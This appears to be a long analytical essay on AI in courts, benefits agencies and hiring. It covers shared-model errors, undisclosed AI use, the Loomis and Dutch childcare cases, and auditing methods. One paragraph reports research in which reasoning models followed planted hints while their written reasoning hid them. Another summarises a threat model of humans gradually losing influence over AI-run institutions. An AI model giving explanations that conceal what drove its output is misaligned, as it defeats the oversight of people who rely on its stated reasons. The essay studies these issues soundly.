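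The backward-looking argument works better for the predictive systems that agencies already use. A model trained on past approvals will tend to repeat the office's old standard until somebody retrains it, even if the world has changed. A new illness, for example, would have no history of approvals. Human examiners are slow to adjust too, but a few of them usually start deciding differently, and others can then argue about those decisions.

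### Does AI end the argument?

In the child-protection trial in Colorado, teams with a risk score talked more about the family's present situation, which counts against Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI cuts out reflection. The software gave one number to people who still had to agree on what to do. Hartzog and Silbey would have a much stronger case if it had replaced their meeting.

Automated payments to the survivors of American veterans come closer to what critics of AI in institutions fear, because no official wrote the defective letters or had reason to question them. An analyst warned about the problem early, but nothing changed, so having someone in a position to notice it was not enough.

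The paper's evidence for isolation comes largely from a survey by Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues on "workslop", AI-written work that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received some, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% thought them less trustworthy. This harms an office in which people depend on each other's drafts. But careless work annoyed colleagues before AI, and the survey did not follow any office to see whether trust collapsed or people told the sender to stop.

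### Ten employers and one model

The damage described so far affects one institution at a time. When many institutions rely on the same model, applicants can suffer even if each institution stays as competent as before.

If a good applicant applies to ten employers that each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that makes the same judgement each time, the chance is 20%. Good applicants are wrongly rejected twice on average in both cases, but independent mistakes are spread among them, so nearly all find a job, while the shared model gives every rejection to the same fifth of them.

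In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule wrongs people when it shuts them out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. They accept that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. If one employer rejects applicants whose surnames start with M, that is foolish, but an applicant has no general right to sensible treatment from every private firm, and she can apply elsewhere. If employers across a whole field use the same rule, she is excluded from that field, though no single employer may have intended this or even know about it.

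On their view, the usual cure for arbitrariness, finding the bad rule and removing it, is hard to rely on because a complex model may contain many such rules that nobody can see. It can be better to vary the decisions, for example by adding some randomness, so that the same people don't lose every time. Where a model can't reliably tell which of two applicants is better, always preferring the same one doesn't help an employer pick the best applicant, and it guarantees that the other always loses.

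Employers can be worse off too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that when employers share an algorithm, the overall quality of hiring can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own judgement.

In a simplified example, two employers want the one strong applicant among three, and they pick in random order. A recruiter has a two-thirds chance of ranking her first, a one-sixth chance of ranking her second and a one-sixth chance of ranking her last. The software is more accurate, with a three-quarters chance of ranking her first and a one-eighth chance each of ranking her second or last. Each employer hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list, and errors in separate rankings are independent.

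| | Each employer's chance of hiring her | Chance that either hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 46% | 92% |
| Only one uses the software | 51% with software, 43% with recruiters | 94% |
| Both use the software | 44% | 88% |

Each employer does better by using the software, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and both end up with a lower chance of hiring her than when they relied on recruiters. When both use the same ranking, the second employer repeats the first one's mistake instead of having another recruiter take a fresh look at the candidate. The mixed row is the best because it combines the better tool with an independent opinion. If the software were accurate enough, sharing it would beat using two recruiters, so a shared algorithm can do harm but doesn't always.

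Later theoretical work found that sharing an algorithm can benefit some applicants. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a market with many applicants and employers. When employers shared an algorithm, they selected weaker applicants overall, but more applicants got their first choice, because anyone the algorithm rated highly could choose among all the employers. Sharing an algorithm also reduced the advantage of people able to send many applications, since a second application to the same model adds no new chance of success.

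Buying from different companies may not solve the problem for employers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The one-in-ten-million figure is still not a fair description of hiring without AI, because human recruiters share prejudices too, and many of them reject applicants for the same gap in a CV. But recruiters do differ from one another, and an employer who gives up that variety should at least get more accurate decisions in return.

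Ruth can't apply to ten disability agencies, so her protection against a mistaken refusal is that different people review her claim at successive stages. If an examiner and a reviewer each wrongly refuse a fifth of good claims, and their errors are independent, both will refuse only one good claim in 25. If both rely on the same model's reading of the file, that figure could approach one in five, even though two people still sign each decision.

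### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states and economies look after people partly because they cannot run without them. Elections and laws help, but a government also needs its citizens to pay taxes and many of them to work as soldiers and clerks. If it treats them badly enough, it risks strikes, desertion and officials who quietly fail to carry out orders.

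AI could weaken this dependence without disobeying anyone or seeking power. As it does more of the work, more tax revenue comes from the owners of AI systems and less from wages. Each decision to replace workers with AI may be sensible, since an agency that refuses to automate looks slow and expensive beside one that has automated. Companies that grow rich from AI can also influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually and permanently lose nearly all influence over the institutions that govern them.

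There are good reasons to doubt that a state's treatment of people depends so closely on its need for their work. Pensioners do little paid work and children do almost none, yet many states spend heavily on both. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners vote and that the economy needs children's parents, but people don't have to be useful to vote. Oil states, whose rulers need little tax from their citizens, seem to support the argument, and some do neglect their people. But Norway had accountable government before it found oil and kept it afterwards. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and did not find that reliance on oil and minerals generally made them less democratic. Institutions that already answer to the public may therefore remain accountable when they need less labour, at least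 for a time.

Another objection is that people will have AI too. Ruth could have an AI adviser that reads the rules, writes her appeal and warns her when a new law threatens her benefit. This would be a real gain in power for someone who can't afford a lawyer. It would help less if the agency, or a company with opposing interests, had far more computing power. Advice on how to vote or complain is also useful only while somebody has to respond to votes and complaints.

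The argument is a forecast, and no experiment can test it at the scale it describes. Its mechanism is easier to see in a single agency. The public knows about quotas and pressure at the Department of Veterans Affairs partly because employees who handled the claims told reporters. They could do so because the department still needed them to do that work. If software decided the same claims, fewer people inside the agency would know what was happening to veterans, and fewer could slow anything down by refusing to go along.

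## What goes wrong when people do not know that AI took part?

If Ruth Dacey doesn't know that software wrote a summary, she can't ask whether it left out her surgeon's note. This is the most familiar way for AI to go unnoticed, but there are others. A court or agency may not know that its own staff used AI, so nobody checks the output with that in mind. Or everyone may know about the software but not notice that its settings contain a policy choice. The harm differs in each case, and a letter telling Ruth that AI took part would address only some of it.

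### Hidden from the claimant

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs it, overpaid about £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit, because of fraud and mistakes, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Stevens explains in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that the department's most important measure against fraud is a large programme of reviews. Staff ask claimants for documents such as bank statements and check whether their payments are right. Claimants who don't reply can lose the benefit.

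In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Staff still make the decisions, but the department says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews uncover a payment error.

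Most of these people keep their benefit, so the main harm is having to prove their honesty without knowing what raised the doubt or whether the selection was fair. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. If the new model did the same, a disabled claimant couldn't tell, because she would see only her own letter, which looks like any other.

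Benefit reviews can be hard on people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports on a woman whom the DWP reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. A man told Big Brother Watch, which published *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, that the demands put him under "psychological strain", which the lack of explanation made worse. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and raised serious questions about whether the process can stay fair as it expands to millions. The review programme began several years before the model's trial, so these accounts are evidence of what a review can do to someone, but not of how well the model chooses people to review.

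The department does give some general notice. *Social Security Benefits* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records that in January 2025 a minister answered a question about notice by pointing to the Personal Information Charter, which describes how the department uses people's data. A claimant who finds the charter can learn that the department uses machine learning against fraud, but not that a model picked her claim.

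Members of Parliament have trouble finding out too. In October 2026 one asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved justified and how the figures differed between groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave none of these figures, but said that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the trial, because the model picks claims for review, not for fraud investigation. But few readers would have guessed from that answer that the department had such a model.

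The trial could still turn out well for claimants. When 21% of reviews uncover an error, staff have to conduct about 4,760 reviews to find 1,000 incorrect claims, and about 3,760 of those reviews disturb someone whose payments are right. If the model raised the rate to 40%, staff would disturb only 1,500 such people. The public can't find out whether the model does anything like this unless the department publishes the results.

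### Hidden from the court

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained strange mistakes. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A company lawyer then wrote to point out that the opinion misstated the outcomes of several earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in them. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

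Wingate replaced his order and at first attributed the problems to clerical error. In October, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published letters in which both judges explained what had happened. A law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy and without telling anyone. A law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

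Here the judge was among those who did not know that a language model had written the draft. Judges learn what mistakes their clerks make. A tired clerk may misread a case or miss a better one but rarely makes up a quotation, so a judge can sensibly concentrate on the reasoning and trust the quotations. That approach fails with a language model, which may make up quotations. If this judge had known, she would have looked up every citation.

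Both judges said that the normal checks had not happened, so the hidden AI use was not the only cause. Those checks might have caught the mistakes whether a person or an AI made them. But the discovery depended a lot on luck. The mistakes were glaring, and in New Jersey a well-paid lawyer had a strong reason to look up the cases. Nobody knows how many other orders contain AI-written passages that are subtly wrong, or how many contain passages that are perfectly good. Newer models probably invent fewer citations, which makes a secret draft safer on average but leaves fewer obvious signs when something in it is wrong.

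Neals already had an unwritten ban on AI, but the intern used AI anyway. Neals has since put the ban in writing, and Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft and requires copies of the cited cases. These measures are sensible protection against false citations, but they do less about staff who use AI without saying so. In its interim guidance of July 2025, the federal judiciary only asks judges and staff to consider whether they should disclose AI use.

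### Hidden in the settings

Ruth's examiner would use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), a rules-based program that the Social Security Administration requires for first decisions on disability. It leads the examiner through the five steps in the regulations, from whether Ruth is working to whether she could do some other job, with required fields on each screen. At the end, eCAT produces a standard explanation of the decision, which an appeal judge or federal court later relies on.

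The agency is open about using eCAT, but Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the tool can contain rules that nobody outside the agency notices. Its screens determine the order in which an examiner considers the evidence and which options are available at each stage. If the law allows a line of reasoning that the screens leave out, the examiner is unlikely to follow it, and it won't appear in the explanation. A court reading the explanation can't tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or was never offered it. American agencies usually have to give public notice and invite comments before they adopt a binding rule, but a change to eCAT's configuration could have much the same effect without either.

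Talbert's main example is a change the agency made in version 9.0 of eCAT to stop examiners from accidentally using a regulation called Rule 204.00 to settle a claim. The rule concerns people who can still do heavy work, and it normally leads to a refusal. The change looks like a good one. Someone whose only condition is severe depression may be able to lift heavy boxes all day, and an examiner who applied the rule mechanically would refuse her without weighing the depression. The example shows that the agency can alter examiners' reasoning through a setting, but not that it has harmed claimants by doing so. Still, a setting that blocked a good argument for Ruth would be just as hard for outsiders to see.

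In a more troubling case, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk tool could give officers about people in custody. Talbert cites a study which estimated that this halved the number of releases. The agency made the change without any change in regulations. A notice to each detainee that officers had used a risk tool would have been accurate, but detainees would not have learned from it that the tool could no longer recommend release.

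The remedy for this sort of secrecy is to publish the change itself. Talbert suggests that agencies consider public consultation when use of the system is compulsory in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, its design rules out lawful reasoning across many cases, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. The last condition seems too strict, because a tool that can never recommend release matters to someone in custody even if no judge reads its output.

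The Universal Credit model will also involve a choice of this kind. Someone has to decide how high a score triggers a review, and so how many honest claimants the department will accept reviewing for each mistake it finds. That is a political decision, though it may look technical to whoever sets the threshold.

### Would people game the criteria?

Institutions usually defend secrecy by saying that openness helps cheats. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee recommended that DWP publish specific figures on how its data analytics and machine learning affect claimants. The department refused, saying it must not reveal details of its models that people could exploit. Meg Hillier, then the committee's chair, disputed that the figures would create that risk, according to PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims*.

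Hillier was right about the figures. Knowing that a model flags disabled people twice as often as others, or that a fifth of reviews find an error, doesn't help a fraudster decide what to write on the form. Knowing the exact criteria could. If a model picked out people who report savings just below the legal limit, a dishonest claimant could report half as much to avoid being flagged, so the department has good reason to keep such a rule secret.

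Other criteria are hard to game. Claimants can't change their age or nationality to avoid a review, so hiding whether a model uses these criteria does little to prevent fraud. Claimants would also need that information to make a discrimination complaint. A gang with many stolen identities might choose those the model is less likely to flag, but the argument holds for most ordinary claimants. Some of the secrecy is even harder to justify. Big Brother Watch reports that officials considered even a tool's programming language too sensitive to release, and that the department now withholds information it used to disclose.

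The case for secrecy also depends on how much money it protects. An older DWP model scores requests for advances, which tide people over until their first Universal Credit payment. It directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, according to a letter from the department's top official reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. He added that wider improvements in control had indirectly prevented far more fraud. The new model may save more, but anyone who claims that openness would ruin it should estimate the loss.

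American tax audits suggest a middle way between secrecy and full disclosure. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept secret the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit, but it publishes audit rates by income and has let outside researchers work with its data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS, which doesn't collect data on race, audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. No taxpayer could have worked this out from an audit letter, but the researchers did so without revealing how to avoid an audit.

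### Does disclosure cost trust?

Institutions have a less respectable reason for not disclosing AI use, because people trust them less when they admit it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which participants put less trust in professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who disclosed AI use than in those who said nothing about it. The effect persisted under various wordings of the disclosure, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was weaker, but still present, among participants who thought AI was accurate. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

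This last finding favors disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose admitting to AI use lowers trust in someone by ten points and being exposed lowers it by twenty. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. An intern in a judge's chambers faces a choice like this, and so does an agency that writes to millions of people who cannot check. People and institutions will probably disclose AI use least often when they are least likely to be found out.

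The experiments don't include a benefits office, which matters because an investor who distrusts a fund can take her money elsewhere, while Ruth has only one place to apply. If disclosure makes her trust the office less, the office may see more appeals and complaints, some of them groundless. That would be a real burden, but it is a weak argument for silence, because Ruth's trust would then depend on her not knowing something she considers relevant, and she would have good reason to feel deceived if she found out. An office with a good tool can tell her about it and show her how often the tool is wrong.

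### When is disclosure owed?

No agency could usefully tell people about every piece of software used in their case. A reasonable standard is material influence, under which the institution must tell people about the AI if the outcome could have been different without it.

Whether software needs to be mentioned depends on what it does in the case, not on what its maker calls it. A spelling checker that corrects "recieve" in Ruth's decision letter can't change whether she gets the benefit, so nobody needs to mention it. If the same product rewrote "can sit for twenty minutes at most" as "can sit for twenty minutes", it could affect the decision, and its use would need to be mentioned.

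An AI summary of Ruth's medical records is harder to classify because it recommends nothing, and an official could honestly call it a clerical aid. But the missing surgeon's note shows that a summary can determine the outcome of a case, so the office should tell her that it used one. A useful notice would enclose the summary and ask her whether anything important is missing. The office would owe her this even if the summary was complete, because nobody can know in advance which summaries will mislead an examiner. The test therefore has to apply to a type of use rather than to each claim.

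A risk score easily passes the test when it feeds into the final decision. Even in the Dane County bail trial, where the judge often rejected the formula's recommendation, the score must have changed at least about one decision in twenty. The Universal Credit model is a less obvious case because it never determines what anyone receives, but it helps determine who must go through a review, which imposes its own demands and deadlines. The review letter could say that a computer model helped to select the claim. This would hardly tip off a fraudster, who learns of the review from the letter anyway. For the many people whom the model scores but does not select, a public entry should be enough.

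Almost anything could change an outcome, even a spam filter that blocks an email from Ruth's doctor, so the test needs to consider how likely a change is. An agency could measure this by having examiners decide the same files with and without the tool, allowing for how often examiners disagree anyway. If two examiners without the tool reach different results on eight files in a hundred, and an examiner with the tool differs from one without it on nine, any influence is too small to worry about. If that second figure were fifteen, the influence would be large enough to matter. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and it shouldn't be an agency that would rather not disclose its use of AI.

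The test covers what to tell the public, but it can't help an institution that doesn't know what its staff are doing. Neals could not have disclosed what his intern had hidden from him. Institutions should therefore require staff to record AI use internally at a much lower threshold than for public disclosure, including for research and rough drafts, and should not penalize them for admitting it. For a tool like eCAT, institutions should also apply the test to each change in the settings, because a person who knows about the tool may not know about a recent update.

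### What registers and notices achieve

Canada has gone further than most countries in disclosing its government's use of AI. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system in decisions about people, and must publish the result. In November 2025 the government also opened a public register of AI in federal institutions, which listed more than 400 systems at launch.

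One published assessment covers a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but it can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment and an official peer review with what applicants wrote in five Reddit forums. The documents disclose that the model is a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, and that the department kept it because it is easier to explain than the alternatives the reviewers suggested. The assessment gives less detail about which facts the model uses or what makes an application complex. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk call for a written explanation, and many supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

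Applicants had to guess what would help their applications, and asked one another how much money to show and whether an American visa would speed things up. One said a friend had set aside C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover but was refused for insufficient funds. The department rated the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, while applicants wrote about parents who might miss a birth.

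Some of this confusion has little to do with AI. Officers make all the refusals, so these applicants were mostly confused by human decisions and standard letters. People who post on Reddit about visas are also more likely than most applicants to have had trouble. These applicants needed reasons more than notice that AI was used, because they wanted to know what had gone wrong with their own applications, which the register does not explain.

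The same department also uses Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files to help officers work faster. The department says Chinook is a spreadsheet, not AI. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the condensed version and sent generic refusals. A disclosure duty that depends on the word "AI" can fail to cover a tool like this, while one based on material influence would cover any summary that could change the result.

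The visa system also deliberately hides some information from officers. They don't see the sorting rules or the system's assessment of an applicant, which should stop them from relying on that assessment. Hiding AI output from an official can therefore be a safeguard, as long as the institution knows what it is hiding and why.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes close to a material-influence test. It calls for public bodies to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. Central government departments have had to comply since 2024, though under policy rather than law. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) draws on one record to describe a tool that searches Universal Credit claimants' messages for certain words and phrases, gives them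 weights and marks a message as urgent if the result passes a threshold. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the record for the older fraud model, explains that a machine learning classifier assesses the risk of each request before payment. Such descriptions are useful to researchers and journalists, but they are on a government website, and a claimant would have to suspect something before she thought to look there.

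Under Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, will have to inform those people. High-risk uses include many in public benefits, hiring, migration and the courts. The Act has its own version of the material-influence test. It exempts systems in these fields that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome. This exemption would cover a spelling checker but never a risk score that profiles people. It may also cover a case summary, because the Act exempts "preparatory" tasks and an agency could argue that summarising a file merely prepares it for a human. Ruth's surgeon's note would be good evidence against that argument.

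These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those that score benefit claims, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, so some Europeans may wait even longer to be told that AI helped decide their case.

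## What goes wrong when nobody can check how the system decides?

If the agency told Ruth Dacey that software had scored her claim, she still wouldn't know whether the score was any good. Someone would have to find out how the system reaches its results and which people's cases it gets wrong, and four things can prevent this. A company may keep its method secret. An agency may keep no record of what its system did. A model may be too complicated for anyone to follow, even with access to the code. And software may produce readable explanations that don't reflect what produced its output.

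The remedy depends on why nobody can check the system. If it is a trade secret, an independent expert can examine it in confidence. If nobody kept records, a later review can't examine them, so staff have to make records at the time of each decision. Publishing a complicated model won't make it understandable, but an agency can test how it behaves or use a simpler one. If the stated reasons may be false, someone has to change the facts of a case and check whether the result changes as those reasons imply.

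Most people also lack the training to read an algorithm, an obstacle that Dowding and Taylor (2024) list in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, following the researcher Jenna Burrell. This obstacle is serious for Ruth but smaller for an agency, which can hire someone trained.

### A secret formula in a Wisconsin court

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited his high risk score from COMPAS, the tool in the fairness dispute described earlier, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The company behind COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, because he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity without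 knowing how the company calculated it.

Eric Loomis lost 7–0 in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The justices reasoned that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence and that Loomis could check the facts about him in the report. But they restricted later use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to lengthen or shorten a sentence. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* explains that officials who present a score must warn that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that studies have questioned how it classifies Black offenders.

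Being able to check the facts in a report gives a defendant little protection. He may confirm that it lists his age and arrests correctly and still not know how much each one counted, so he can't argue that the formula gave one of them too much weight. Warnings about the score don't help him much either. A judge who is told that a score may be unreliable, but not how unreliable or in which direction, can only ignore the warning or guess how to adjust for it.

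Even without seeing the formula, Wisconsin could have compared past defendants' scores with whether they reoffended to find out how often the tool was wrong about people with scores like Loomis's. To find out why it gave him a high score, an expert would need the formula, or at least permission to change his answers and run the program again. A court can order such access and protect the company from competitors by forbidding the expert to share what she learns. A state can instead choose a tool with a published formula, such as the Public Safety Assessment that Dane County tested. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case on June 26, 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the Wisconsin ruling stood.

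### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and corrects the amount later. From about 2011 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, pursued suspected fraud so harshly that a missing signature could cost a family everything it had received. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, often demanding tens of thousands of euros back, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) attributes the harm to many causes, including rigid readings of the law and a failure to act on warnings. Software was only one cause, but it helped determine which families officials investigated.

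The tax authority began using a "risk classification model" in 2013. It trained the model on past applications, some correct and some incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The fullest account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The model combined several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, into a score between 0 and 1. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Being a non-citizen raised the score but couldn't make it high by itself. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, in principle all those above 0.8, and could hold back a family's payment during the check.

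The officials did not know why the system had selected these cases. If an official had known that a case was selected because of a long journey to the childcare centre, he could have asked about the journey and perhaps closed the case. Without a reason, he could only search the whole file for something wrong, and the rules were so strict that he had a good chance of finding it.

The discrimination came to light because outsiders noticed a tax official's records of parents' nationalities. At the end of 2016 a childminder agency in Eindhoven saw an Excel file that listed parents' second nationalities, according to NL Times' *Investigation launched into ethnic profiling at Dutch Tax Authority*. In April 2017 the regulator was told of such files and of a suspicion that the tax authority used nationality to decide whom to check. The authority denied both in July 2017, but in April 2019 the director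 of its benefits office admitted that the denial had been wrong or incomplete. That month the regulator's investigators visited the office, questioned staff and demanded the model's scorecards, which listed the points for each indicator, including citizenship. The regulator's chair later said that the tax authority had misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

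The original suspicion was partly mistaken. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, so the second nationalities in the Excel files did not affect its scores. The tax authority had also removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018, before the investigators arrived, because retraining had shown that the indicator no longer helped predict errors.

Missing records limited what the regulator could establish. The tax authority said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but it had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the indicator's use only from then on. In 2013 an official also requested monthly counts of applications by nationality, to look for signs of organised fraud. He later deleted the queries, citing data protection rules, and one set of results survived only because a colleague still had a copy.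 Nobody can now tell how often the authority ran these searches or what it did with the results.

The government argued that asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rejected this because the question sorts people by whether they hold Dutch nationality. The regulator also considered the indicator discriminatory. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country legally, and the model had no indicator for that. The finance ministry was fined €2.75 million, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

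Removing the citizenship indicator from the scorecard may not have stopped the model from selecting people of foreign descent more often than others. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that their odds of selection were 8.39 times as high as other people's in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. If the model had picked 1% of other families in 2014, it would have picked about 8% of families of foreign descent. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so the citizenship indicator could not have raised their scores. Other indicators probably did, though the ratios don't show which ones or whether the families differed in other relevant ways. To find this disparity, an auditor would have needed to know whom the model selected as well as what was on the scorecard.

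In 2024 the regulator warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Is a simpler method less accurate?

Once somebody obtained the Dutch model, it turned out to be simple enough to fit on a scorecard. A language model's output depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it rejected an application. Dowding and Taylor accept that opening such a system to inspectors achieves little if the inspectors can't understand what they find. Institutions could instead use a method that people can follow, though many expect it to be less accurate.

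In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested two automated screening methods on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. A committee had already chosen 323 of them for expert review. One method looked for words on a hand-made list that reflected the programme's priorities. The other used a language model to read each proposal's objectives and decide whether they fitted those priorities. The researchers counted a result as correct if it matched the committee's decision.

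| | Keyword list | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the committee | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| Committee's choices kept | 255 of 323 | 148 of 323 |
| Committee's choices wrongly excluded | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejections wrongly kept | 115 | 96 |

The keyword method was no less accurate than the language model. The language model matched the committee's decisions only slightly more often than rejecting every proposal would have (66.3%). Its mistakes were also worse, because it wrongly excluded proposals that reviewers would then never see, whereas reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that passes the screening. When the keyword list wrongly excludes a proposal, staff can see which words were missing and add them to the list.

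But this is a weak test of what language models can do. The researchers don't name the model, and the fixed exclusion rules they added to the language-model method may have caused some of its wrong exclusions. They also don't report testing the word list on proposals they had set aside. And the committee may have been wrong about some proposals, in which case a method that matched its decisions was wrong too.

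A simple method sometimes performs worse than a complicated one, as in the New York bail study, where a standard regression offered a smaller gain. An agency can measure this difference on its own cases before it buys a system that nobody can follow. If the simpler method does about as well, it has little reason to buy the opaque one. The agency may do better to choose the complicated model and test it thoroughly if the simpler one would wrongly refuse many more people.

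### Reasons that don't match the result

Language models can also write a convincing explanation for almost any result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Other recent research suggests that written reasoning reveals more on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach the answer. But a model may not need written steps to refuse a routine claim, so the reasons in a refusal letter could leave out whatever mattered most in the decision.

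Asking the model to explain itself again only produces more text of the same kind, so an auditor has to experiment. Suppose the software refuses Ruth's claim, and the stated reason is that she can sit for an hour. The auditor changes the hour to ten minutes and reruns the claim several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. If the software still refuses her, the stated reason was at best one of several. The auditor can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as Ruth's name, to see whether the decision changes.

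*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) turns this idea into a routine check on software that scores job applicants. The method scores everyone twice, the second time with traits such as sex, race and age set to those of the favoured group. If the pass mark is 70 and a woman's score rises from 66 to 72 on the second run, the software would have passed her but for those traits. The auditor doesn't need to see the code. In a test on census data, reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the people harmed in this way, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership alone. Barach, an independent researcher, has not tested the method on a real hiring system. It also can't find discrimination through a clue that nobody thought to list, such as a gap in a CV after having a child.

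### Are officials any easier to check?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein reply that people are opaque too. A manager who rejects a Black applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment were swayed by sympathy but wrote about precedent. An investigator can test software by running the same case repeatedly with only the defendant's race changed, but can't do this with a judge, who would remember the first version.

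They also distinguish the program that scores people from the process of building it, which involves most of the human choices. An investigator can examine each of those choices if the law makes institutions keep the data and the program. They accept that this advantage disappears without such a law.

The Dutch tax authority discriminated through its model and also through searches its officials ran themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The regulator could point to a line on a scorecard to show the model's discrimination, but it had to piece together the officials' searches from interviews and surviving files.

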